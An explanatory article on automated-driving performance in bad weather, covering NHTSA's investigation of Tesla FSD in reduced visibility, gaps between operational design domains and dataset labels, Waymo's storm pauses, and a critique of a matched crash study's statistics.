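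In March 2026 the regulator upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which could provide the basis for seeking a recall, Transport Topics reported. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes and 3.2 million vehicles, including newer model years, with six more incidents to examine. The number of deaths was still one.

The second document also narrowed the alleged defect from FSD's reaction to poor visibility in general to its degradation detection system, the software that should detect when the cameras' view is impaired and warn the driver. Tesla introduced this software when it began to drop radar in mid-2021. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the software failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no warning until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further such crashes, and in each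 one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Perception failed in two ways, by missing a vehicle and by not detecting the loss of visibility. Detection benchmarks measure only the first failure. A detector that misses a car in fog may do no harm if the driver gets a warning in time.

Tesla began developing an update on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

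NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent to Tesla in July, defines reduced visibility as conditions that the car cannot clear, and notes that wipers may clear general rain and headlights may deal with darkness. The investigation therefore provides little evidence about ordinary night driving, although night causes some of the largest drops in performance in benchmark tests.

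In the letter, NHTSA asks for the greatest distance at which FSD detects and classifies objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. It also asks for the true and false positives and negatives of the software that detects poor visibility. True negatives matter here, unlike in object detection, because drivers will learn to ignore a warning that goes off on clear days. NHTSA also wants to know why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime.

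Tesla had until 12 August 2026 to answer. By early December the case appeared to be still open, with no recall.

NHTSA selected the nine crashes because they happened in poor visibility, so they can't show whether FSD crashes more often in fog than in clear air. NHTSA also believes such crashes may have been under-reported, because Tesla described limitations in its data and labelling that prevented it from identifying them consistently. In its July letter, NHTSA asks for monthly mileage by driving mode but not by weather, so even a complete answer would not give a crash rate for fog.

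### The operational design domain

The operational design domain (ODD) is the written list of conditions in which an automated system may drive. It can limit the area, type of road, speed, time of day and weather. A robotaxi has to stay within its ODD or stop safely, because it has no driver to take over. With driver assistance, the driver has to know the system's limits. NHTSA asks Tesla to compare 15 public statements with the system's real capabilities, including Elon Musk's "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions".

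A test on a weather slice supports an ODD only if the slice matches the limit. The limits in this table are invented, but the labels come from real datasets:

| Possible limit in an ODD | Nearest dataset label | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Rain up to 10 mm per hour | "Rainy" in BDD100K | Covers everything from drizzle to a cloudburst |
| Visibility of at least 200 m | "Light fog" in Seeing Through Fog | Covers 100 m to 1 km, judged by eye |
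| Snowfall up to 1 cm per hour | Snow below the "heavy" level in K-Radar | Same threshold, but one label for a whole drive |
| No flooded roads | "Flooded" in Robusto-2 | Gives no depth |
| At night, only roads with street lamps | "Night" in BDD100K | Does not record street lighting |

In the second row, a good score in light fog could come mostly from frames with 800 metres of visibility, even if the model did poorly at 200 metres. Testers would need real recordings with measured visibility and rainfall, because synthetic fog is a poor substitute.

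The car also has to detect when it is leaving its operational design domain (ODD), which is a weather classification task. Yoo and colleagues found that faint conditions, such as light fog at night, are hard to classify.

### When robotaxis stop for the weather

Waymo wrote in an October 2025 post that its cars could handle rain, fog, sandstorms and freezing temperatures, and that it was still validating them for snowier weather. It had driven tens of thousands of miles in snow, less than a thousandth of its total of over 100 million fully autonomous miles. The company promises clear guidelines on when its cars will run in local conditions, but the post gives no threshold for rainfall, snow depth or visibility. A spokesperson told Smart Cities Dive that Waymo would pause operations if the weather was beyond what its technology could handle.

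Gizmodo points out that robotaxi companies have historically worked in places without snow. Moving to a colder city doesn't guarantee that their cars will encounter it. Westword reported that after Waymo arrived in Denver in September, the city had its hottest, driest winter in nearly a century. A lack of snow-related crashes there that winter would therefore be weak evidence that the cars can handle snow.

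On 18 November 2026, Waymo suspended its Bay Area service because of heavy rain and local flooding, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (2026). Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that several cars had been unable to get through flooded streets and had caused traffic jams. Five days later, the company stopped the service before the worst weather arrived. ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) attributes this to forecasts of severe storms, exceptionally high tides and official safety advice.

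These reports don't show whether perception was at fault. A car may fail to detect the water, detect it but estimate its depth wrongly, or estimate the depth correctly but have no safe way out. Better training images might help with the first problem but not with the third. Object detection tests wouldn't show whether perception was at fault either, because even in XWOD's flood images the boxes mark only vehicles and people. A detector with a perfect score might not recognise a flooded road.

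Pauses also distort comparisons of crash rates. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service* (2026), Waymo said it had tracked the November storm and reduced its fleet before the full suspension. Suppose human drivers and robotaxis both crash twice per million miles in light rain and ten times in heavy rain, and a tenth of human miles in rain are in heavy rain. The human rate in rain is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.8. If the robotaxis stay parked in heavy rain, their rate is 2.0, so they look 29 per cent safer although they are no safer in the same weather. Stopping protects passengers, but it doesn't show that the cars' perception systems work well in rain.

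### How many human crashes involve bad weather

Human drivers crash in bad weather too, so a count of crashes by automated vehicles needs a human baseline. Chen and colleagues cite averages from the US Federal Highway Administration for 2019 to 2023. Weather played a part in about 745,000 crashes a year (12 per cent of all crashes) and 3,800 deaths (9 per cent of traffic deaths), as well as 11 per cent of injuries. Waymo (2019) quotes an older Department of Transportation estimate of 21 per cent of crashes.

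A difference in definition could account for part of that gap. In a set of about 35,000 California crashes, 5.2 per cent happened in rain and 10.3 per cent on a wet surface, so including crashes on roads that were still wet after the rain had stopped would roughly double the share.

None of these percentages measures how dangerous bad weather is, because they don't account for how many miles are driven in it. If 8 per cent of all miles were driven in bad weather, a 12 per cent share of crashes would mean a crash rate about 1.6 times that of good weather. If 15 per cent were, the rate would be lower than in good weather.

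### Matched crashes in rain and at dawn and dusk

The California figures come from *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024). To make human and automated crashes more comparable, Abdel-Aty and Ding matched each of 548 crashes of vehicles built to drive themselves with five crashes of ordinary cars. The matched crashes happened at the same place or, if there were too few, at a similar place within 5 miles. They also controlled for road type, day of the week and time of day.

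They then used conditional logistic regression, which compares crashes only within each matched group. For rain, it estimates

odds ratio = odds that an automated crash happened in rain ÷ odds that a human crash did

while holding the other variables in the model constant. An odds of 1 to 19, for example, corresponds to a share of 5 per cent. The study's supplement by Abdel-Aty and Ding gives the percentages from which the counts in this table follow:

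| Condition | Automated crashes (of 548) | Share of all human crashes | Matched odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 16 (2.9%) | 5.2% | 0.34 (0.20 to 0.58) |
| Dawn or dusk | 14 (2.6%) | 4.9% | 5.25 (2.55 to 10.79) |
| Fog | 5 (0.9%) | 0.3% | not in final model |
| Dark, with street lighting | 118 (21.5%) | 27.5% | not in final model |
| Dark, without lighting | 2 (0.4%) | 0.9% | not in final model |

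Abdel-Aty and Ding conclude that automated vehicles are less likely than human drivers to crash in rain but over five times as likely to crash at dawn or dusk. They suggest that radar helps in rain and that sensors may adapt too slowly to changing light.

The study can't support such claims about risk, because it compares crashes with other crashes, not with miles driven safely. Abdel-Aty and Ding write that direct comparisons aren't viable while exposure is so unequal. Matching by place and time of day doesn't equalise the weather, since one crash may have happened in a wet January and its match in a dry July. Suppose human drivers cover 5 per cent of their miles in rain and automated vehicles 2 per cent, and rain raises the risk of both by the same factor. The odds ratio would then be about (0.02 ÷ 0.98) ÷ (0.05 ÷ 0.95) = 0.39, close to the published figure. The supplement also compares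 crash rates by weather, but its formulas use average yearly traffic, which isn't broken down by weather.

The odds ratio of 5.25 for dawn and dusk is hard to reconcile with the raw data, in which these hours account for a smaller share of automated crashes than of human ones and the odds ratio is about 0.5. Matching on time of day should bring the two shares closer together. But if the model had no other variables, a ratio of 5.25 would mean that only about 14 of the 2,740 matched human crashes happened at dawn or dusk. This would be 0.5 per cent, a tenth of the share among all human crashes. The adjustment for other variables may explain the discrepancy, or the two sources of crash reports may define dusk differently. The finding is a reason to examine low sun and changing light more closely, but it is based on only 14 automated crashes, which is too few to estimate risk.

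The lack of a night effect is not reassuring either. Crashes matched on time of day usually happened in similar light, so the model has little chance of detecting a difference between darkness and daylight. Only two crashes involving automated vehicles happened on unlit roads, where a camera has the least light.

The matched analysis doesn't appear to exclude crashes in which a person, rather than the computer, was driving the automated vehicle. In the wider dataset, automated vehicles rear-ended human-driven ones in 67 crashes, and a person was driving the automated vehicle in 72 per cent of them.

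The result for rain also depends on which vehicles count as automated. The wider dataset includes 1,001 crashes of cars with driver assistance. Based on the published shares, about 18 per cent of these crashes happened in rain, compared with about 5 per cent for vehicles built to drive themselves. With both types pooled, rain accounts for 11 per cent of crashes, twice the share for human-driven vehicles. But the driver-assistance crashes come from a national database and the human-driven ones from California, so climate may explain part of this difference.

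Operators could supply much of the missing information. Waymo describes each car as a mobile weather station, so it could presumably publish miles and crashes by measured rainfall, visibility and light, and the hours when it kept cars off the road. For each crash, an operator could report when the system first detected the other road user and when it began to brake. Late detection would suggest a perception problem, while a late reaction after timely detection would suggest a planning problem.
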